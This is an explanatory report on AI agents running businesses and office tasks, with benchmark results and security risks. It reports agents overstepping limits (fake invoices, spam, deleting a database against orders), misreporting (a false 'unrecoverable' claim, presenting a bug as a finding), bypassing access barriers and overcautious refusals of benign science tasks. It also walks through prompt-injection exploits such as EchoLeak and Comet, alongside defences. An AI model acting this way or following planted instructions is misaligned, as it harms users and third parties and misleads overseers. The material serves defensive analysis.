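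A real supplier would hold the firm responsible for what its agent wrote. Firms that let agents negotiate should therefore tell them which tactics are off limits, as well as telling them to get the lowest price. Software can check some claims before an email goes out, for example by comparing what the agent says the firm currently pays with the purchase records.

### Businesses with real customers

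In spring 2026, Andon Labs signed a lease on a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presents the café as a success, and Distill Intelligence, a site that collects company news, gives sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor. That figure doesn't show whether the café made money, because it leaves out rent, wages and ingredients. Mona also accepted a loss on at least one event for publicity.

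Agents without clear limits have caused trouble for strangers as well as losing money. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes an experiment that gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

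Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. The agents had spent about $360 on real transactions, while running the models cost around $2,800. Any calculation of what an agent-run business earns should include the cost of running the models, which can be much larger than what the agents spend.

In an earlier trial by the same company, starting with an existing product didn't help the agent much. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. The agent made several sound changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue.

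On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published results from the largest and most recent test of this kind. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon had each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The agents also had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

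Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the result for each business. The totals are below, with spending worked out as revenue plus loss:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because the ranking is by profit and it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three, and Astra had worked out that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs attributes this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra also read the rules so literally that it turned customers away, and it asked for human help 21 times.

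Fable 5.2 came closest to running a business. It sold funeral programmes printed the same day and energy reports that builders need for permits, but the advertising for both cost too much. The funeral business took in $338 from two orders and still lost $503.

All 12 sales came through Google Ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. If Fable had reached 4% with the same clicks and the same average order, its revenue would have been

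$$698 \times \frac{4}{1.7} \approx \$1{,}640$$

That is still slightly less than the $1,711 it spent, even before counting the cost of filling the extra orders. So Fable would have needed cheaper advertising or higher prices as well as a more persuasive website.

Three days is very little time to make a profit, and Andon Labs didn't run the same test with human entrepreneurs, many of whom would probably have lost money too. But the models also differed in ways that a longer test wouldn't necessarily change. Gemini 4 Neon got more done without help than the other two, partly because it was willing to enter made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. Neon also promised customers things it didn't yet have. An owner who looked only at how often each agent asked for help would have preferred Neon.

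## How do agents do on longer jobs and in companies' daily use?

Agents complete most requests that stay within one department's software. They complete far fewer that cross several applications, and only a small minority of whole professional projects. But scores on projects are rising fast. The best result on one set of freelance jobs rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. There is much less evidence from companies' daily use. Surveys show that many firms have started using agents, but they don't show how often the agents get the work right.

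### Requests within one department

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027; released November 2026) tests agents on 420 requests in an invented company with 75 employees. Each request concerns one of seven functions, such as finance, procurement or human resources. For one request, the agent must find the head of the design department, identify that person's main email account and turn on an out-of-office message.

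An agent passes if the database ends in the right state and a second language model judges that the agent produced the expected answer. The researchers ran 14 models in five harnesses (the software that runs a model's loop and supplies its tools). They also varied how the agent finds its tools, for a total of 124 combinations, and gave each combination one attempt at every request. Pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass rate, but it passed only 57.4% of attempts on Thinkingbox-Bench, where the agent also has to get information from a customer.

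| Kind of request | Requests | Tool calls in the reference solution (average) | Median pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct action | 105 | 1.5 | 83.8% |
| A chain in which later steps need earlier results | 140 | 3.3 | 71.8% |
| Several elements, such as filters, conditions and checks | 175 | 7.7 | 56.6% |

Longer requests are harder, but errors build up more slowly than one might expect. If every tool call carried the same independent risk as in the simplest requests, the pass rate for the longest ones would be

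$$0.838^{7.7/1.5} \approx 40\%$$

and it was in fact 56.6%. Some failures probably have little to do with length, such as a reply that leaves out something the requester wanted to know. The median combination got the database right in 82.6% of requests but the answer right in only 74.9%. (The first figure is a little flattering, because some requests only ask for information and need no change to the database.)

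The choice of harness typically changed a model's score by 8.6 points between the best and worst of the five, and by as much as 15.4 points for Qwen3.6-Plus. Letting the agent search for tools, instead of showing it all 135 to 198 at once, raised the score by a median of only 1.1 points and took about five extra steps.

The absolute scores call for some caution because the requests are in Chinese, the ten models that ran in every set-up all come from Chinese developers, and the researchers used pilot results to choose the last 120 requests. The evidence that complexity lowers pass rates is stronger, since the simplest requests had the highest pass rate in all 124 combinations.

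### Work that crosses applications

Adding a second application seems to make a task harder even when it doesn't make it longer. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 181 desktop tasks involving 17 ordinary programs, such as Excel, Word, Chrome and the mail program Thunderbird. The agents used mouse and keyboard commands, and about 78% of the tasks needed at least two programs.

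The best model, a December 2025 preview of Gemini 3 Flash, completed 20.4% of the tasks. It completed 35.9% of tasks in a single program, 17.5% of tasks that followed a fixed sequence across several programs, and 14.0% of tasks where the next step depended on what the agent found. To isolate the effect of using several programs, Li and colleagues compared tasks of similar length, about 11 actions each. Agents completed 46.2% of those in one program and 14.3% of those in several. The groups are small, since only about 40 tasks in the whole benchmark use a single program, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

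I wouldn't use the 20.4% as an estimate of what agents can do today. The test allowed 40 steps for the hardest tasks, which need about 28 on average even without mistakes, so agents had little room to recover from an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer than 1% of the tasks, which suggests that the mouse and keyboard commands the benchmark required every model to use didn't suit it. Models have also improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, another test of computer use, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

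WindowsWorld also includes a few impossible tasks, such as ones that depend on a missing file. The agent should report that the task can't be done, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only one case out of six. An agent from the automation company UiPath was right half the time, but mainly because it tended to declare any task incomplete.

### Real sessions in messy folders

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a messier workspace than most benchmarks do. The researchers reconstructed 200 tasks from real users' sessions on the agent platform DuMate, including the files each user had at the time. They then removed programs the agent needed, interrupted the network for several seconds at a time, and put outdated files with similar names in the folders. Most tasks combined different kinds of work, such as finding information on the web and writing a document from it.

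The researchers paired five agent products with four models. Scores ranged from 0.58 for OpenClaw to 0.85 for DuMate's own agent, both running on Claude Opus 4.8, so a firm's choice of agent product alone could leave it with a score 0.27 lower. But the tasks came from DuMate's users, and several of the researchers work for Baidu, so a test built from another platform's sessions might favour a different product.

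These scores are not success rates. They give 30% weight to a list of yes-or-no checks and 70% to a language model's opinion of the finished files. DuMate with Opus 4.8 passed 90.9% of the checks, and a task has about 6.3 of them. If the failed checks were spread evenly, the share of tasks that passed every one would be

$$0.909^{6.3} \approx 55\%$$

Failures usually cluster, so the real share is probably higher, though it can't exceed 90.9%. Most of the checks are basic, such as whether a file exists, opens and contains the required content.

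Adding many misleading files lowered Hermes's score by 20 points and Claude Code's by 19, but DuMate's by less than two. An office with six versions of the same price list should therefore test an agent on its real folders, or clean up the folders before using one.

Niu and colleagues also read the logs of 50 unsuccessful runs for each of two products and assigned one main cause to each run:

| Main cause of failure | DuMate | Claude Code |
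|---|---|---|
| Didn't finish, or ran out of time | 28% | 32% |
| Did the work wrongly or misused a tool | 30% | 22% |
| Missed a requirement or relevant context | 14% | 36% |
| Couldn't cope with a missing program or failed connection | 24% | 6% |
| Other | 4% | 4% |

With 50 runs each, only large differences mean much. Missed requirements are probably the most troublesome failure for a business because the result can look complete, whereas an agent that runs out of time leaves an obvious gap.

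### Why tests of professional work disagree

Some benchmarks go further and ask for a finished piece of professional work. Their scores differ so much that a reader could cite one to argue that agents can already do office jobs and another to argue that they can't do them at all. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026:

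| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Kind of work | Research and writing in 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Design, video, audio and other media |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare with a person's work | A model checks a list of facts | Experts compare with a person's work |
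| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| Top model | GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Task length alone can't explain the pattern in the scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet its top score was less than half the top score on GDPval.

One reason is that the agent has to find more for itself in APEX-Agents, where it works in a file system full of duplicates and unrelated projects, than in GDPval, where each task comes with only the relevant files. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folders also contain another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe. The task writers also used language models to make the tasks harder, so they may be harder than ordinary work in those professions.

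The standard for success differs too. GDPval's 74% includes ties, and GPT-5.2 Pro's work beat the human version in only 60% of comparisons. For the Remote Labor Index, the work must be at least as good as a freelancer's, for which the client paid about $600 on average. In one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features. Models are weaker at visual work like this than at text, and the computers they were tested on ran Linux, which can't run standard programs such as Photoshop.

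GDPval's tasks are the closest of the three to most office work, but the test is the least like an ordinary day in an office. In all three, the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. It can't ask the client to clarify, and it doesn't have to know its colleagues' preferences. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more and spend more of their time checking, rather than that agents will replace whole jobs.

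### Whole projects with newer models

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that agents now complete 16% of freelance projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. Part of the rise comes from better working conditions. The first tests allowed one hour per project and supplied little of the necessary software, while the new ones allow up to 24 hours of computing time and supply more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticises each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the earliest models and scored only 4%, so stronger models or the critic must account for much of the remaining rise.

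Refusals can make a strong model's score harder to interpret. Agents' Last Exam tests long tasks whose outcomes can be checked. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of them because it mistook science questions for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests. The older Claude Opus 4.8 then took over partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer, so a customer could pay for the stronger model and unknowingly get the weaker one's work. The evaluators had to report results with and without the affected tasks.

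Even recent models rarely produce professional tax work that a firm could file. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* consists of 50 assignments with 1,789 client files. The agent also has to spot issues the client has overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 passes 9.6% and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%.

To pass, the work must earn at least 95% of the available marks, and a threshold like this turns fairly good work into a very low score. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the agent meets each one 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will meet at least 19 of them in only

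$$0.8^{20} + 20 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{19} \approx 7\%$$

of attempts. A benchmark with partial credit would give the same agent 80%, which is the more useful number if an accountant will revise the return anyway.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks each from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers still count every one of the tasks as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

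GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities, and someone who read only the write-up might have believed it. Fable 5.1's errors were easier to see. For example, it produced a chart with far too much information, despite having many examples of Epoch's style to work from.

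Epoch repeated the exercise in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees. This result slightly understates what agents can do, because Epoch removes tasks they have mastered. For example, it dropped a task about making basic charts after Fable 5.1 got an acceptable result on the first try most of the time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

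A benchmark's choice of professions can matter as much as its choice of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable and left out government and real estate, arguing that many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of a top model. The ranking is therefore of little use to a firm that wants an agent to process invoices.

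### Tasks from companies that sell agents

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks taken from seven companies that use agents in their main business. The tasks keep features that benchmark designers usually remove, including vague instructions, unstated requirements and information scattered across several kinds of document. The companies' experts helped define what counts as good work.

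The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, OpenAI's agent, so the surrounding product again made a large difference. Results also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Good results in market research would therefore give a company little reason to expect the same in recruitment. The models date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones would presumably score higher, but their results probably still vary by field.

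Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and in 19 the developers did the testing as a side task. Seventeen had little confidence that a new model improved their product. Because these companies build the products themselves, their customers are probably even less able to tell whether an update has made an agent better or worse.

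### What companies report

That lack of measurement limits what any survey of users can show. In McKinsey's global survey from November 2025, 23% of the 1,993 respondents said their organisation was scaling up an AI agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with one. In any single business function, no more than 10% of respondents said they were scaling agents. The figures are a year old, and adoption has surely grown since.

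Other surveys report much higher numbers because their respondents are different. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, in which over 80% of practitioners who gave the stage of their project had an agent in use or in a pilot. But those practitioners build agents, so a high share is to be expected. Respondents may also mean different things by "agent", from a chatbot that looks up orders to a system that issues refunds.

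Managers can reliably report what their company has bought, how many people use it and whether the company has cancelled the contract. They have a harder time reporting accuracy, because most failures look like successes in the agent's closing message, as they did on Thinkingbox-Bench. They also overstate the time saved if they leave out the time colleagues spend on corrections. A firm could provide more convincing evidence by checking a random sample of completed tasks against its records.

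Logs avoid some of these problems because they record what agents did rather than what users remember. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of the tool calls that agents made through its programming interface. Nearly half were for software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for no more than a few percent. A language model judged only 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, but it couldn't see what happened outside the log. The analysis covers one company's customers and doesn't show how many of the tasks succeeded. It suggests that much of the real experience with agents so far comes from programming, where tests catch many errors and a bad change is easy to reverse.

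### Accidents without an attacker

Agents have also done damage when nobody was trying to trick them. No public register records these accidents, so we can't work out how often they happen, but a few have well-documented causes.

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip, though he had asked it only to look. Operator was supposed to get his confirmation before any purchase, and OpenAI acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. The agent could pay because the grocery site had his card on file.

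The second accident happened in July 2025, while the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had instructed it to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Its output then stated wrongly that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. If he had believed the false report, it could have done more harm than the deletion. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate the databases its agent uses for development from those customers rely on.

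In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox, but her real one was much larger, and the agent had to read more text than the model could hold. The software automatically shortened the text, and her instruction to wait was among the parts it lost. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

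## What are the risks of giving an agent access to accounts, and what reduces them?

The egg purchase, the deleted database and the emptied mailbox were accidents. But an agent with account access also gives outsiders a new way to attack, because anyone who can email its user can give it text to read. Attacks on the newest models usually fail, but a firm should still plan for one that succeeds. The most dependable protections limit what an agent can do after a successful attack.

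### How an email can take over an agent

Suppose a manager asks a mailbox agent which of today's emails are urgent. The agent searches the mailbox, and the software adds twenty messages to the same text that contains the manager's request. One is an advertisement from a stranger, who has hidden a paragraph below the offer in white letters on a white background. The paragraph is written for the agent and laid out like a notice from the mail system.

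An ordinary mail program can't follow the instructions in that paragraph, because its own instructions are in its code and the email is only data to display. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Developers label where each part comes from and train models not to follow instructions in tool results. But the model still has to tell them apart correctly every time, even in text that somebody wrote to make it fail.

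*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario like this one. Planted text gets the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees a normal list of urgent messages and misses the deadline.

The damage can be much worse if the agent can also send information out. In 2025, Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to content from outsiders and the ability to communicate externally. When an agent has all three, a stranger's email can make it look up a contract and send it to the stranger. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

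A mailbox supplies the first two, since it holds private correspondence and accepts mail from anyone. The third, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook because email is only one such way. An agent that opens a web page can put a customer's name in the URL it requests, and an agent that invites an outsider to a meeting can put a contract's terms in the description. A hijacked agent can also spread the attack by emailing the same planted text to its user's contacts, whose own agents may read it.

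### Attacks on real products

The best-known case in an office assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and made public in June 2025. An attacker could have used it to extract data without the victim clicking on anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Text planted in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into the address of an image. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent those details to the attacker. Any email, file or chat that Copilot had retrieved could have leaked this way. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

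A few months later, the security firm Noma found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. This time the planted text came in through a web form for sales enquiries. If an employee then asked the agent about the new lead, the text could make the agent send customer records to an outside address. Salesforce had a list of permitted addresses, but the registration of one had lapsed, and Noma bought it for $5. Salesforce recovered the address and began enforcing a stricter list in September 2025.

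Browser agents have the same weakness and can often reach more accounts. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's Comet. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion in which a comment contained hidden instructions. Comet looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's open Gmail tab and posted both as a reply to the comment. Perplexity issued a fix, which Brave later found incomplete.

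Researchers carried out all three attacks, and no public report describes criminals using them. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have seen very few signs of an attack.

### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024), an early test of this problem, gave agents simulated email, chat, banking and travel accounts and planted hostile text in what they read. Attacks on the best agents of the time succeeded in less than a quarter of cases.

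A fixed set of attacks becomes a less useful test as developers learn to block them, so Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest instead. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for a share of $40,000. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools were more vulnerable than those that controlled a screen or wrote code.

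Because of the rule about concealment, these rates are lower than the share of attempts that did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 hid it in only 24% of cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in about

$$\frac{0.5\%}{0.24} \approx 2\%$$

of attempts. On the other hand, the contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess both.

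More capable models weren't reliably safer. The developer mattered more, which suggests that resistance depends largely on training for this particular problem.

The contest's platform belongs to Gray Swan, a security company that now uses successful attacks as a benchmark. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. The Decoder reported the Claude results, and the other two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

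| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra is uncertain because the two companies may have used different settings or versions of the benchmark. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is more certain because OpenAI tested both models the same way.

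A cheaper model from the same company can be much easier to attack. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content. Cross reports 97.13% for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. If the two figures are comparable, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of browser agents, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. "Auto mode" here includes a filter for planted text and an automated check of the agent's actions:

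| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios with a success, safeguards off | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0 |

Anthropic ran the version with every safeguard off only for comparison, and customers never get it. Auto mode may still let some attacks through. None succeeded in 110 scenarios, but the true success rate could be as high as 2.7% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Anthropic also reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who could practise against auto mode itself might do better, and Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attacks of that kind easily beat defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

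Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in attempts where an older model took over the work. Fable 5.1's safety filters sometimes triggered this switch, as they did on Agents' Last Exam. Claude Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, or about 121, and these accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. About one in six of these attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than 1% when no other model took over. A firm that buys the newest model should therefore also ask which models can replace it partway through a task.

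Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, on 9 November according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates above may not apply to either model.

### Small rates and many messages

The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also gives the chance that at least one of *k* hostile messages succeeds, if each has the same probability *p* and they succeed or fail independently:

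| Success rate per message | 10 hostile messages | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

An agent that reads 160 emails every working day reads about 40,000 a year. If one in 200 contained an attack, the agent would receive 200 attacks a year, and even if each had only a 0.1% chance of succeeding, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did. Most mailboxes surely get far fewer attacks than that today, and the attacks are surely clumsier than those the contestants wrote. But sending them costs almost nothing, and a company with 500 agents would receive 1,000 hostile messages if each agent received two.

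The formula exaggerates what a persistent attacker gains against a single agent, because attacks cluster in the same way as ordinary failures. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, when it controlled a screen with its safeguards off. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Independent attempts would have reached that level by the eighth:

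$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^8 \approx 79\%$$

So some scenarios resisted almost everything, while others gave way quickly.

If a company runs many identical agents, an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. In the contest, a single attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

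A long record of failed attacks doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. Willison (2026), in *26th June 2026*, discusses a public challenge to hack an AI assistant, in which 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were typical of what an agent will face, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, but a more skilled attacker could succeed more often. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent anywhere that a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

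### Stolen tokens, malicious add-ons and excess access

An attacker who steals an agent's access token can get into the accounts it opens without having to trick the agent. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's sales chat agent, to copy records from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the records for passwords and access keys to other systems, and also got into a small number of Google mailboxes connected to Drift.

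Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, about twelve days after the theft of records began. The affected firms had connected Drift earlier and its tokens kept working, so the theft did not require a mistake by any of them that month.

Malicious add-ons are harder to spot than stolen tokens because they do what the user installed them for. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported on postmark-mcp, a free MCP connector that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher had no connection to Postmark. The first 15 versions worked normally, but the next added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the publisher. The package disappeared from the public library after Koi's discovery, but that didn't remove installed copies.

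A firm could have read an early version's code carefully and found nothing wrong. The better precautions are to use connectors from the service's own maker, turn off automatic updates and review each new version before installing it. Holding updates for review delays fixes, including security fixes.

Excess access makes each of these problems worse. An agent that only needs to read one team's calendar will often get the whole mailbox, because one click grants both. It can then cause harm even without an attacker. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic email, sales and messaging software with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar records. Even with default rules on when to ask the user, the model disclosed data improperly at a rate of 4.5% and made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%. OpenAI made these tests deliberately hard, so an ordinary office should see lower rates.

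A warning in the software doesn't replace a limit on what the account can do. In another OpenAI test, agents met barriers such as an "access denied" error partway through a task. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low. An agent that finds a second route to a file can use it only if its account permits that route.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

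Narrow permission scopes protect against attacks, theft and honest mistakes because the mail provider refuses any request outside the scope, whatever caused it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends going further by giving the agent only the tools it needs for the current task and checking every tool call against what that user is allowed to do.

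Narrowing an agent's access makes it stop more often. An agent that can read only one project's folder won't find an attachment saved elsewhere, so the user has to fetch it or widen the scope. Scopes can also be too coarse to help. Gmail's drafting scope also allows sending, so an agent that drafts email there has all three parts of the trifecta unless the product itself blocks sending.

For browser agents, the nearest equivalent is a separate browser profile signed in only to the sites the task requires. The attack on Comet needed an open Gmail session, and without one the browser would have stopped at the login page. The drawback of a separate profile is that the user has to sign in to more sites by hand.

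Another precaution is to give the agent its own account instead of its user's. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in Sydney in November 2026 that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as employees have. With a separate account, the log shows whether the user or the agent deleted a file, and an administrator can disable the agent without locking the user out.

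Giving the agent a separate mailbox also keeps most private data out of its reach. Cal, the scheduling assistant from 2016, saw only the emails people copied to it, far fewer than an agent sees inside its user's inbox. But colleagues have to share calendars and files with the new account, the firm may need another software licence, and the agent misses any request that nobody forwards to it.

If an access token is stolen, a short lifetime limits how long the thief can use it. Google's access tokens normally expire after about an hour. To save users from signing in every hour, however, most products also keep a refresh token, which can last for months and which they exchange for new access tokens. A thief who steals the refresh token can do the same. Short lifetimes therefore help most when the refresh token is kept in a separate, better-protected system, or when the user has to sign in again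 for each job. Signing in each time is reasonable for a one-off import of customer records but inconvenient for an agent that checks the mailbox overnight.

Firms should also cancel tokens they no longer use, which doesn't limit the agents they still use. An agent that somebody tried for a week last spring may still have access to the CRM.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions to act

The most thorough defence against prompt injection prevents outside text from influencing which actions the agent takes. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, does this by dividing the work between two models and an ordinary program.

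Suppose the manager writes "send Priya the address of the venue from Tom's email". The first model receives only this request and writes a plan to find Tom's latest email, extract an address and send it to Priya. The second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no tools. The ordinary program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each value came from. If Tom's email contains planted instructions, the second model may return the wrong address, but nothing it writes can add a step or change the recipient. The program can also apply rules, such as never sending text from the finance folder outside the company.

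This design completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo with its protections in force, compared with 84% for an agent without them. That is a small loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack. The guarantee covers only the agent's actions, so planted text can still lead to a false summary or a wrong address for the venue.

Writing the plan in advance probably limits an assistant much more if it has to find its own work. Such a plan works when the user has said what to do, but an always-on agent has to read a colleague's message, see that it asks for an invoice, and send the invoice. Its job is to act on instructions in incoming mail, so it can't simply ignore them and has to decide whose to follow. A rule could let it act on colleagues' requests and report outsiders' requests without acting on them, but a colleague may forward an outsider's text, or a thief may control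 the colleague's account.

A simpler version of the same idea uses two separate sessions. The first reads strangers' mail and fills in a fixed form with the sender, the subject and one of five categories. It has no access to private files and can't send anything. The second receives only the completed form. A form with fixed choices leaves almost no room for hidden instructions, but it also drops any detail its designer didn't foresee.

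### Filters, logs and undo

A filter checks what the agent reads or is about to do and blocks anything suspicious. Filters are easy to add and have become much better. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent with Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. But on the screen-control test of Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards only lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

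EchoLeak also got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, because the researchers worded theirs as if they were meant for the human recipient. Any filter that judges meaning will miss some attacks and block some harmless messages, such as an email from the IT department about how staff should configure their agents. Fixed rules about destinations check less, but they are harder to evade by rewording a message. For example, mail software can hold every message to an address the company has never written to. This rule would suit an accounts department better than a sales team, which writes to new addresses all day. Somebody also has to keep the list of allowed destinations up to date, as the $5 address in the Salesforce case shows.

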